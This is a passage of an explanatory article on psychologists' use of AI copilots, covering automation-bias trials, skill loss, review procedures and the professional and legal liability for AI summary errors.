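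Attention may also fall once a tool has proved reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

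Those are very large effects, but a tool that is wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment also doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because the readers might have followed the wrong ones anyway.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Knowing about the problem does not seem to solve it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is Qazi and colleagues' preprint of a randomised trial that NEJM AI published in 2026. They tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half received error-free recommendations.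 For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians offered error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if it had no effect on the others, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

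The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other. The trial also had only 44 participants, who diagnosed written cases under time pressure.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios in random order, five without an AI recommendation and 12 with one. The researchers invented the recommendations and made a third of them wrong. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated each antidepressant for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice.

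| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 0.357 |
| Clinician with a correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Clinician with an incorrect recommendation | 0.299 |
| The simulated system alone | 0.667 |

Incorrect recommendations clearly made the clinicians' choices worse (by 0.058), while the small gain from correct ones (0.027) could have been due to chance. On these estimates, taken at face value, the system would do more good than harm only if fewer than about a third of its recommendations were wrong. The clinicians ignored many correct recommendations and still followed some incorrect ones. Their confidence stayed between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 in every condition, so they had little sense of when a recommendation had misled them.

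Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. But the more familiar clinicians also tended to be less accurate and more confident. Distrusting the system doesn't help much if two thirds of its advice is right. The researchers recruited participants through social media for a $20 gift card, and scores were low throughout, so small differences in this study deserve caution.

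No comparable experiment with psychologists or psychotherapists seems to have appeared. The nearest one tested autism assessment, a task that psychologists often share. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 paediatricians and trainees real case records, some with software that underlines possible signs of autism and suggests a diagnosis. Accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right two thirds of the time and trainees never were, but the percentages imply that trainees made only four such decisions. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, citing research by Farmer and colleagues, says that practising psychologists too sometimes adopt computer-generated interpretations without deliberation.

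Some clinicians dislike AI output on principle, but this is a poor safeguard against errors. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists read summaries of notes about a hypothetical patient with depression. They rated a summary lower if they believed AI had written it, whether or not its content was correct. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The same paper cites a more encouraging study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. They were classifying images in their own specialty, so they had good grounds for disagreeing.

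### Whether skills fade

If long use of a copilot weakens a psychologist's skills (deskilling), it also weakens her ability to notice what a draft has left out.

The best-known evidence comes from gastroenterology. As van Zyl recounts, doctors who had used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies later found fewer of them without it. Their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22%. The study compared two periods, so it can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients. The result also may not apply to psychologists, because finding a growth on a moving image is unlike working out why a client keeps cancelling appointments.

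Van Zyl also cites a laboratory experiment in which people who had written essays with a language model wrote worse when they lost access to it. He takes the brain recordings from that experiment as evidence of lasting changes in the capacity to think, but a study of essay writing can't establish nearly that much. He acknowledges that direct evidence on psychologists is lacking and that he relies on neighbouring fields.

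People may also learn a system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended them to ambiguous cases. The Society's work group worries about a slower version of this in therapy, in which clinicians absorb the account in their own AI-drafted notes as they reread them. A record full of symptoms, for example, could gradually change how they understand the client.

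Trainees have the most to lose, because they may never acquire the skill. The work group suggests that training programmes consider delaying AI scribes until a trainee can write an adequate note unaided. It also wants supervisors to ask what assumptions an AI-generated formulation rests on, what it leaves out and how it fits what the trainee knows of the client, and to show trainees the outputs that they, as supervisors, have rejected. Experienced psychologists could write an occasional note or formulation without the copilot to maintain their own skill. Nobody seems to have tested whether these practices preserve skill, but they take little effort.

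### A review procedure

The following procedure takes the teacher's case in week six, when her score of 17 sets off the alert.

1. Before opening the copilot's explanation, the psychologist writes down her own view: "Worse since her father died. Haven't asked about alcohol or tablets for weeks. Keep the plan for now."
2. She opens the copilot without giving it those lines. It attributes the change to grief, lists sertraline as current medication and suggests continuing with the plan.
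3. She traces each claim that could affect the teacher's care to its source. The link beside "sertraline" opens the family doctor's referral letter, which is more than six weeks old. It shows what the doctor had prescribed then, not what the teacher is taking now.
4. She looks for what is missing, working from a fixed list and not from the draft. The list might cover suicidal thoughts, medication, alcohol and drugs, safety at home, physical illness, recent events and what the client wants.
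5. She asks the teacher the open questions and decides what to do.
6. She records any disagreement with a reason: "Copilot attributes change to grief. Possible, but medication not confirmed. Asked today."

The procedure applies the four habits that the Society's work group recommends in its report of September 2026: reasoning independently before consulting AI whenever feasible, verifying what it produces, protecting confidentiality, and reviewing AI-assisted documentation before it enters a record. The work group says psychologists should check any claim about the law against the statute, and confirm that cited studies exist and support the point. When reviewing notes, they should look particularly at the treatment strategy and the reasons for each intervention, because AI scribes may record symptoms in more detail than what the therapist did about them. To protect confidentiality while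 checking, a psychologist shouldn't paste a draft into a general-purpose chatbot for a second opinion.

The work group argues that a psychologist should reason through a case before consulting the copilot, mainly because she can then compare its conclusion with her own and treat it as a second opinion. The work group says that if she asks the copilot before forming a view of risk, she has delegated the judgement "whatever the note says afterward".

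The best trial of this advice gives it only partial support. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other answered first and then revised. Physicians averaged 75% before seeing any AI output, 82% when they saw it second and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the last two scores could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9% better.

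This result makes sense if the AI is usually right. On these cases the AI alone scored higher than the physicians did without it, so being drawn towards its answers mostly helped them. The researchers did not plant errors, and they describe the trial as exploratory. Nobody has shown that a therapy copilot's formulations are better than the psychologist's, and she can't tell in advance which ones are wrong. Writing down her own view first is a reasonable precaution, particularly for risk, diagnosis and formulation. It makes little difference when the copilot is only formatting a letter.

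The same trial shows why she should not tell the AI her view in step 2. The researchers checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had received the physician's answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An AI that has read her opinion is more likely to repeat it, and she may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

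A psychologist can't form a view of a 300-page record she hasn't read, but she can write down the questions she needs it to answer, such as whether the client has ever attempted suicide or been in hospital. After reading the copilot's summary, she can search the original for words like "overdose" and "admitted". This search would have found the electrician's 2015 hospital letter in a few seconds, but it would miss a letter that described the event in words she didn't think of.

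### What the software and the clinic can do

The work group accepts that awareness isn't enough and says safeguards must be structural, yet its four practices depend mostly on each psychologist remembering to follow them, even when tired. Software can make some of them harder to skip. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides earlier attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the AI is.

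A compulsory edit is meant to push people in this way, but a rule like Talkspace's doesn't require any thought about the client, since deleting a comma would apparently satisfy it. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* proposes active confirmation or editing only for clinically important content, and a clear route for escalating high-risk cases. Confirmation can become automatic too, especially if every note has ten boxes to tick. A better design would hide the draft until the psychologist had filled in the field for current risk. This would enforce the first step of the procedure and give the clinic a record of what she thought before she saw the output.

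Explanations are less helpful than they sound. In the antidepressant experiment, some recommendations came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the prediction. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw these facts scored 0.262, the lowest result in the study and clearly worse than their 0.357 without any recommendation. A short list of true facts about the patient can make a bad conclusion look well founded. When the recommendation was right, Jacobs and colleagues found no significant benefit from any type of explanation. A link to the source is more useful because it lets the psychologist test a particular claim, as she did with the sertraline.

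The evidence for displays of uncertainty is better. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training and six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a percentage and a red, amber or green light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

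The Psypilot article warns that confidence scores can encourage over-reliance, which seems to contradict this result. The difference may be that the percentage in the trial was the average rating of three language models from different families, so it did not depend on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer. A similar check on a session note might well catch the invented breathing exercises, because they aren't in the transcript. It couldn't reveal that the teacher had stopped her tablets if she hadn't yet said so, and a clinic would have to send the transcript to more companies. Other models may also spot errors planted by researchers more easily than errors a model makes by itself.

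A clinic could also ask a colleague to review cases in which the psychologist and the copilot disagree. Everett's system made this easier by producing a table of agreements and disagreements with a critique of each diagnosis, although it failed to display the table in 10% of the cases where the AI went second. Reviewing only disagreements saves colleagues' time and makes sense for decisions about risk. But it misses cases in which the psychologist and the copilot agree on a wrong answer, and a psychologist who has already adopted the copilot's view will have no disagreement to refer.

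None of these measures shows how well a clinic's staff check the copilot's output. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing this by planting mistakes in AI-generated advice and seeing whether people recognise them. They use health care as their example but report no trial results. In a therapy clinic, the software would have to stop a psychologist from signing any note that still contained a planted error, or the drill could harm a client. Using invented cases would be safer, though staff would probably check those more carefully than they check their own notes.

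Planted errors would measure the clinic's detection rate more reliably than any one psychologist's. Suppose each psychologist gets 20 a year. One who usually catches 70% would find 14 on average, and one who usually catches 40% would find eight, but both are about equally likely to find exactly 11. Ten psychologists would produce 200 results, which would easily show whether the clinic's overall rate was closer to 70% or 40%.

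A sampled audit, in which someone compares a random selection of signed notes with the recordings, would measure real errors. The sample needs to be large. If 3% of signed notes contain a serious error, an audit of 50 notes has about a one in five chance of finding none. The clinic would also need to keep some recordings until the audit, with the clients' consent, which conflicts with deleting them quickly.

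### What thorough checking costs

The numbers in this example are invented. A psychologist signs 25 AI-drafted notes a week for 46 weeks, or 1,150 a year, and 5% of the drafts, about 58, contain a serious error. If she catches 70% of these, about 17 end up in her clients' records, compared with about 35 if she catches 40%.

A psychologist can't easily tell what share of the copilot's errors she catches. A reviewer who catches 70% of them sees about 40 in a year, while one who catches 40% sees only 23. The less careful reviewer therefore has more reason, from her own experience, to trust the tool and check it even less.

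A more accurate copilot doesn't necessarily mean that fewer errors get through. If an update reduces the error rate to 2%, the drafts contain 23 serious errors a year. But if the psychologist then checks less carefully and catches only a quarter of them, 17 still get through, as many as before the update.

Suppose a psychologist needs ten minutes to write a note herself and three to skim and sign a draft. The full procedure, in which she writes her own lines first and traces the important claims to the transcript, takes eight minutes. Checking only risk, medication, diagnosis and treatment changes takes five.

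| Method | Minutes per note | Time saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the note herself | 10 | None |
| Skimming the draft | 3 | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| Checking the most important lines | 5 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Full procedure | 8 | 50 minutes |

If skimming catches 40% of serious errors and the full procedure catches 70%, the full procedure takes an extra 96 hours a year and catches about 17 more errors, or one for every five and a half hours. That seems well worth it for a missed suicidal statement, but less so for a wrong date. The shorter check looks like the best compromise for routine notes if most serious errors occur in the lines it covers, which a clinic could find out from an audit. The full procedure could then be kept for new clients, risk assessments and changes of treatment. A fair comparison would also count the errors in notes that psychologists write themselves, since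 psychologists forget things.

The table assumes generous savings. If a psychologist saved only about one minute in ten, as users of the better scribe did in the trial with physicians, and added two minutes of checking to each note, she would lose 25 minutes a week by using the copilot.

Any clinic that uses a copilot to fit in more appointments uses up the time its psychologists need to check the notes. If it books two extra clients a week because of the 2 hours 55 minutes saved, it is assuming they will skim. They will still sign every note, and European law may oblige the clinic to give them the training and authority to oversee the system, but they will have about three minutes to check each one.

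## Who answers when the copilot is wrong

A psychologist who has three minutes to check each draft will eventually sign one with a serious mistake. The assessment example with the electrician shows who might have to answer for it.

Suppose the copilot's summary of a patient's 300-page record leaves out the hospital letter about his overdose in 2015. The psychologist reads the summary but not the record. At the interview the patient says he goes to bed hoping he won't wake up, but he denies having a plan. She doesn't ask about past attempts because she assumes the summary covers his history. She rates his risk as low, signs the assessment and gives him the next free appointment, in three weeks. Before then he attempts suicide and survives with a lasting injury. He complains to the licensing board and sues.

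### The licensing board

A licensing board decides whether a psychologist is fit to practise. It can reprimand her, order training or supervision, or take away her licence, but it doesn't compensate the client. It can act without proof that her mistake injured him.

Many American boards apply the APA's Ethics Code or rules based on it. The version in force took effect in 2017 and doesn't mention AI, but it covers computer-scored tests. Psychologists "retain responsibility" for how they apply and interpret assessment instruments even if they use an automated service, and they must choose such services on evidence of validity. For a summary of old records, which isn't a test, a board might rely more on another standard, under which psychologists base their opinions on information "sufficient to substantiate their findings". A low risk rating looks weak by that standard if the psychologist relied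 on a summary, whether written by a person or an AI, without reading the record or asking about past attempts.

A December 2024 draft revision of the code is more direct, making psychologists responsible for the content of their work, including findings and recommendations, when they use AI. But APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme of sessions for its August 2026 convention, still refers to a "current draft", so the 2017 code remains the one to follow.

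The APA has also issued *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025), which its Mental Health Technology Advisory Committee developed. It asks psychologists to put patient safety first and to stay competent when they use AI. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, the guidance also says that a more sophisticated tool doesn't reduce the need for human oversight. The Society describes the guidance as brief and notes that the APA still has no formal guidelines on AI.

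The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB), whose members include licensing bodies in the United States and Canada, has described how a complaint might proceed. Its *AI in Psychological Practice*, an account of a 2026 talk by the psychologist Ernest Wayde, states that accountability "does not shift to AI". Investigators would ask whether AI was involved, whether the psychologist critically evaluated its output, and whether the record is accurate and complete. They would also look for evidence of independent judgement. The electrician's psychologist would do badly on most of these questions, because she read the output without comparing it with anything and signed an incomplete record.

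According to the same article, there is little agreement on how clinicians should verify AI output. A board could therefore find that she checked too little even though nobody had told her how much was enough.

Representatives of all six boards in ASPPB's *AI in Psychology Regulation Across Six U.S. and Canadian Boards* agree that responsibility stays with the psychologist. Some boards have begun to say what they would consider, and Quebec's professional order lists the psychologist's training with the tool, the client's consent, the tool's validity and reliability, human verification, attention to the tool's biases and limits, and the potential for harm. This list helps a psychologist more than simply being told she is responsible, because she can use it to show that she chose a well-tested product and used it carefully. Arizona's board has not endorsed AI for risk assessment, so a psychologist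 there might find it especially hard to defend letting an AI summary settle a risk rating.

The New Zealand Psychologists Board takes much the same position. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2026) hold psychologists accountable for any AI output they choose to use, and warn that overlooking an omission can lead to harm. The guidelines aren't binding, but a disciplinary body may use them to judge a psychologist's competence. They compare choosing an AI tool to choosing a psychological test. Psychologists don't have to be experts in the technology, but they need to know what the tool is for, how accurate it is and what it does with data. The Board also tells them to use only tools whose makers publish enough information to evaluate them. Buying a copilot from a vendor that won't disclose its testing may therefore be a mistake in itself, even before the psychologist uses it with a client.

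### The malpractice claim

ASPPB's articles on AI discuss how boards might handle complaints but cite no court judgment or disciplinary decision about an AI summary. Predicting how a court would treat the electrician's claim therefore means applying the ordinary law of negligence. He would have to show that each of four things is more likely true than not.

He can easily show that she owed him reasonable care, because she had accepted him as a client. He must then show a breach, which means she did less than a reasonably competent psychologist would have done in her position. Courts usually decide this with the help of expert witnesses. His expert would say that any competent psychologist asks about past attempts when a client hopes not to wake up, and that searching the record for "overdose" takes seconds. Her expert might reply that few psychologists read 300 pages before a first interview,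 and that without a copilot she would have relied on a short referral letter. That is a reasonable defence of how she handled the record, but it doesn't explain why she didn't ask him about past attempts.

Breaking the Ethics Code doesn't by itself make a psychologist liable, as the code explicitly states. But an expert may still cite the code as evidence of what competent psychologists do.

Causation is often harder to prove. The electrician has to show that he would probably not have been injured if she had taken proper care. Suppose a psychologist who knew about the overdose would have made a safety plan with him and seen him within days, and that such care prevents three in ten attempts among clients like him. Since seven in ten would happen anyway, her mistake probably didn't cause his injury, and his claim fails even if her breach was obvious. If the same care prevented six in ten attempts,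 he could recover full damages. Some American states soften this rule by letting patients recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome.

Her lawyer might also argue that the electrician's own act broke the chain of causation. That argument is weaker against a mental health professional whose job included protecting him from that risk. Finally, he has to prove harm, which his injury establishes. Damages could cover his treatment, lost earnings and suffering.

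The board and the court may decide differently. If proper care would have prevented only three in ten attempts, the psychologist could lose her licence and still win the lawsuit.

Disagreeing with the software can also count against the psychologist. Suppose the copilot finds the hospital letter, but she ignores it because she thinks it belongs to another patient with the same name. The system's log is now evidence that she saw the warning. Or suppose the copilot flags the client as high risk and she decides that he doesn't need an urgent appointment. In the earlier example, about 96 of every 100 flagged clients would not attempt suicide, so dismissing one flag may be a sensible decision. But if he does attempt suicide and the case goes to court, the jury will hear only about him, not about the flagged clients who were safe.

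Experiments with mock jurors suggest that clinicians who disagree with an AI can face more blame. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who accepted or rejected AI advice. Participants judged doctors more harshly for rejecting advice to give standard care than for accepting it. Both studies used short written scenarios about medicine, and real jurors hear far more evidence.

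A psychologist who worries mainly about lawsuits might therefore act on every alert, even by calling the police or seeking compulsory admission, and so protect herself in ways that harm her clients.

### The employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule often doesn't cover independent contractors, so contract therapists may be more exposed than salaried ones.

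The clinic can also be negligent in its own right, for example by buying the copilot without testing it, failing to train staff, or booking so many appointments that nobody can check a summary properly. Ahpra, Australia's national regulator of health practitioners, says in *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* that either the practitioner or her organisation should test a tool before using it with patients. The medical device regulator's approval of a tool doesn't change the practitioner's responsibility.

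*How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide from the publisher of The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry, spreads accountability across clinicians, health systems, developers and regulators. It recommends auditing a tool after it goes into use, for accuracy and for drift, a change in performance over time. It also recommends that training cover the risk of "negligent delegation", which here would mean giving the copilot a task that a careful psychologist would not trust it with.

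In the electrician's lawsuit, the clinic's appointment schedule and internal e-mails would be important evidence. Suppose an audit in January had found that summaries missed one in 20 past suicide attempts, and the manager never told the staff. The psychologist would still have to explain why she didn't ask about past attempts, but the clinic would struggle to blame her alone.

Psychology licensing boards regulate psychologists, so a manager who isn't one may face no professional discipline for a schedule that made it impossible to check the copilot's output. Under the Ethics Code, a psychologist whose employer's demands conflict with the code has to say so and take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict. She would therefore have to object to the schedule, but the code gives her no power to change it.

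### The vendor

The vendor's contract with the clinic probably requires a professional to review all output and limits what the vendor has to pay if something goes wrong. Some also contain an indemnity clause, under which the clinic agrees to cover claims against the vendor. These terms bind the clinic, but they don't normally prevent an injured client from suing the vendor directly.

He could claim that the vendor was careless in designing or testing the software. He could also try product liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI in a case about a teenager's suicide. That was an early ruling about a consumer chatbot, so it is only weak guidance for a case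 about a summary that a professional was supposed to check.

The vendor would say that the psychologist was supposed to catch the copilot's mistake. Her review of its output can help the product avoid medical device regulation in the United States, and it also helps the vendor argue that the mistake was hers.

How the omission happened should affect who is responsible. If the letter was ordinary text and the language model left it out, the vendor can point to its warning that summaries may be incomplete. If the letter was a scan that the software couldn't read, and the summary gave no sign that 40 pages had been skipped, the electrician has a stronger case. A search for "overdose" would also have missed the scanned letter, and a simple message about unread pages would have prompted her to check them.

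The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it somewhat easier for clients to claim compensation. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Whether one missed letter makes a summary defective is still open to argument, because these tools are widely known to omit things sometimes.

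Some American states are moving the other way. In ASPPB's *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, Alex Siegel, a lawyer and psychologist who directs its professional affairs, says that some jurisdictions, which he doesn't name, make mental health professionals ultimately responsible for their use of AI and hold the platforms harmless. A law that gives the psychologist "full responsibility", as in Illinois, makes her the person her board would discipline, but it doesn't necessarily protect the vendor from a lawsuit. A law that holds the platform harmless does, which leaves the client with one fewer party to claim from.

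### Whether the arrangement is fair

A psychologist may be blamed when her copilot is wrong, even if she could have done little to prevent the error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human nearest to a failure can take the blame for it despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

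One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The valve was stuck open. The operators made mistakes, but the panel had misled them. A summary that mentions no overdose can mislead in a similar way, because the psychologist may take it to mean that the patient has never overdosed when it means only that the software didn't report an overdose.

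Lawton and colleagues apply a related idea to health care in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that when AI makes a recommendation and a clinician has the final say, she may bear legal liability that the people who designed, bought and ran the system should share. The electrician's psychologist can't inspect the model or change its instructions. If she is an employee, she probably didn't choose the product or decide how many clients to see.

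Making the psychologist bear the whole cost also gives the vendor less reason to prevent the error. Suppose 5,000 psychologists each sign 1,150 AI-drafted notes a year. If a flaw in the software adds one minute of checking to each note, they spend almost 96,000 hours a year compensating for it. The vendor might be able to fix the flaw in a few weeks, but it has little financial reason to do so if it never pays for the harm.

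The best reply is that clients need someone they can identify and hold to account. The electrician has met his psychologist and can look up her licence. He doesn't know which company supplied the language model, whether another company wrote the instructions, or who at the clinic switched the feature on. If he had to find this out before anyone would answer him, each company could blame the next. The psychologist was also the only one who heard him say he hoped not to wake up and could have asked what he meant.

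Sharing responsibility might also make clinicians less careful. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy argues that accountability depends on practitioners feeling that their judgements are their own, and that habitual reliance on AI weakens this feeling. A psychologist who believed the vendor would be held responsible for the copilot's mistakes might be less likely to look for them. This is plausible, but the Society offers no evidence of how strong the effect would be.

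Two psychologists interviewed by ASPPB compare AI to an intern or junior staff member whose work the psychologist has to check. The comparison supports holding the psychologist responsible, since supervisors already answer for their trainees. But a supervisor can ask a trainee which letters he read, watch him improve and give him harder work when he is ready, while a copilot may change overnight because of an update nobody at the clinic requested.

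The objection and the reply can be reconciled, because the client can have one professional who answers to him without that person paying for everyone else's mistakes. Suppose a court awards the electrician $400,000 and finds the psychologist 20% at fault, the clinic 50% and the vendor 30%. Where the law allows it, he can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that party can then recover the others' shares. If the clinic pays, it can claim $120,000 from the vendor. An indemnity clause could instead leave the clinic paying the vendor's share, so clinics have good reason to read the contract before an accident.

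### When it is reasonable to hold the psychologist responsible

It is reasonable to blame a psychologist for an error if she had a fair chance of catching it. For that, she needs time to check, access to the sources, knowledge of how often the tool is wrong, and freedom to disagree with it. The last column of this table adds invented details to the electrician's case.

| Condition | What she needs | What she had |
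|---|---|---|
| Time | A schedule based on how long checking takes | Three minutes |
| Access | The full record and a warning about any pages the software couldn't read | The full record, in searchable form |
| Error rate | How often the summary misses a past suicide attempt | A claim of "98% accuracy" |
| Freedom to disagree | The right to correct, reject or stop using the output without penalty | A correction button, and a manager who questions frequent corrections |

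She can learn very little from the accuracy claim. If his record contains 200 relevant facts and the summary leaves out four, the vendor can call it 98% accurate, even if one of the four is the overdose. She needs the error rate for the facts that could change her decision, measured on records like her clinic's.

On these facts, the psychologist should answer for failing to ask about past attempts. His remark was reason enough to ask, and she could have done so without any information from the copilot. The clinic should answer for a schedule that made careful checking unlikely. The vendor should answer for advertising a figure that hid the kind of error that mattered most. If she had asked and he had denied any past attempt, blaming her for the missing letter would be much harder to justify.

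A solo practitioner has more control because she chooses the product and sets her own timetable. She can decline to use a copilot that fails one of these conditions. An employee may only be able to object in writing, but a dated email saying that three minutes isn't enough could matter a great deal later.

### What to record

Regulators haven't settled how much a psychologist should document about using AI. According to ASPPB, Quebec's order says the clinical record should show whether she used it and for what purpose. A member of New Mexico's board would look for the role AI played and for signs of independent review, although the state's rules don't mention AI. Minnesota's board hasn't decided yet what a progress note should disclose.

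For a routine note, one line naming the tool and saying what she checked is probably enough. A decision about risk, diagnosis or treatment needs more. If the electrician's psychologist had followed the procedure in the previous section, her entry might have read:

> The copilot summarised the client's GP and hospital records on 9 March 2026. I did not read the full record, but I searched it for "overdose", "self-harm" and "admitted" and found an overdose in June 2015 that was missing from the summary. I asked the client about it on 10 March. He confirmed it and said he has no current plan. I think his risk is higher than the summary suggests. We made a safety plan today, and his next appointment is on 13 March.

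In the entry, the psychologist identifies what the software produced, what she checked and what she concluded herself. She also admits that she didn't read everything. Admitting this is safer than using a standard sentence such as "I have reviewed this summary in full", even if it feels risky. The standard sentence is especially unsafe if the system's log shows that she had the summary open for 40 seconds.

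If a psychologist disagrees with the copilot, recording her reason lets a board assess her decision. For example, "Alert dismissed because the letter has another patient's date of birth" shows that she checked the letter, which "Alert dismissed" alone would not.

The psychologist should make clear which ideas came from the software. An expert interviewed by the Australian Psychological Society about its new guidelines warns that some AI scribes now suggest next steps for a client, which can "blur accountability". If a suggestion goes into the signed note without a label, a later reader will assume the psychologist thought of it.

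Some information about the copilot belongs in a file separate from the client's record. ASPPB's Siegel advises psychologists to document carefully how they select and use a product. The file could contain the vendor's test results, the contract, the date of each major update and any concerns the psychologist raised with her employer. Ahpra tells practitioners who are unsure whether their insurance covers their AI tools to ask their insurer. The psychologist should get the answer in writing and ask whether the policy covers the cost of defending a complaint to her board, which some policies cover only up to a lower limit.

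If a client comes to harm, the psychologist should ask the clinic and the vendor at once to keep the original draft and the log, before routine deletion removes them. She should not correct the signed note. If she has something to add, she can write a new entry dated the day she writes it, so that investigators can see what she knew when she made the decision.

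## Testing whether clients get better care

To find out whether clients in general do better when their psychologists use a copilot, researchers have to compare groups of clients, but most studies of copilots measure something easier.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| What researchers measure | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past data or written cases | The software can reach the right answer from the information it receives | Whether clinicians use the answer, and whether real clients supply the same information |
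| Clinicians' satisfaction | Clinicians find the software helpful | Whether its output is right |
| Time saved | Some work takes less time | What the clinic does with the time, and what errors get through |
| Changed decisions | Clinicians act differently | Whether the new decisions help clients |
| Client outcomes | Clients do better or worse | Which part of the software or service made the difference |

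Most mental health copilots have only the kinds of evidence listed in the upper rows of the table. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) evaluated a diagnostic copilot's accuracy and tested its usability with seven mental health professionals. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a language model that chose treatments for bipolar depression about as well as experts, but on a structured test rather than in a clinic. Evaluations of AI scribes mostly measure only time and satisfaction. None of the six evaluations that Ekstrom examined used a validated questionnaire to measure how well clinicians and patients communicated.

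Researchers have tested AI Consult, the Kenyan system mentioned earlier, at several of these levels, which is unusual. It reads the record while the clinician is writing and shows a green, yellow or red light. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it, though the clinicians weren't assigned at random. Every clinician with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved the care they gave. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

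*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed, which had a similar result. Treatment plans improved, but treatment failed slightly more often with the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may help a little, but the trial doesn't establish that it does.

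Clinicians also didn't always follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. A better plan doesn't always change the patient's outcome either, since many people with a fever or a cough recover within two weeks anyway.

*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies of AI tools in routine primary care use, published up to the end of 2025. Only two were trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. In people with muscle and joint pain, usual care did better on one measure of physical function.

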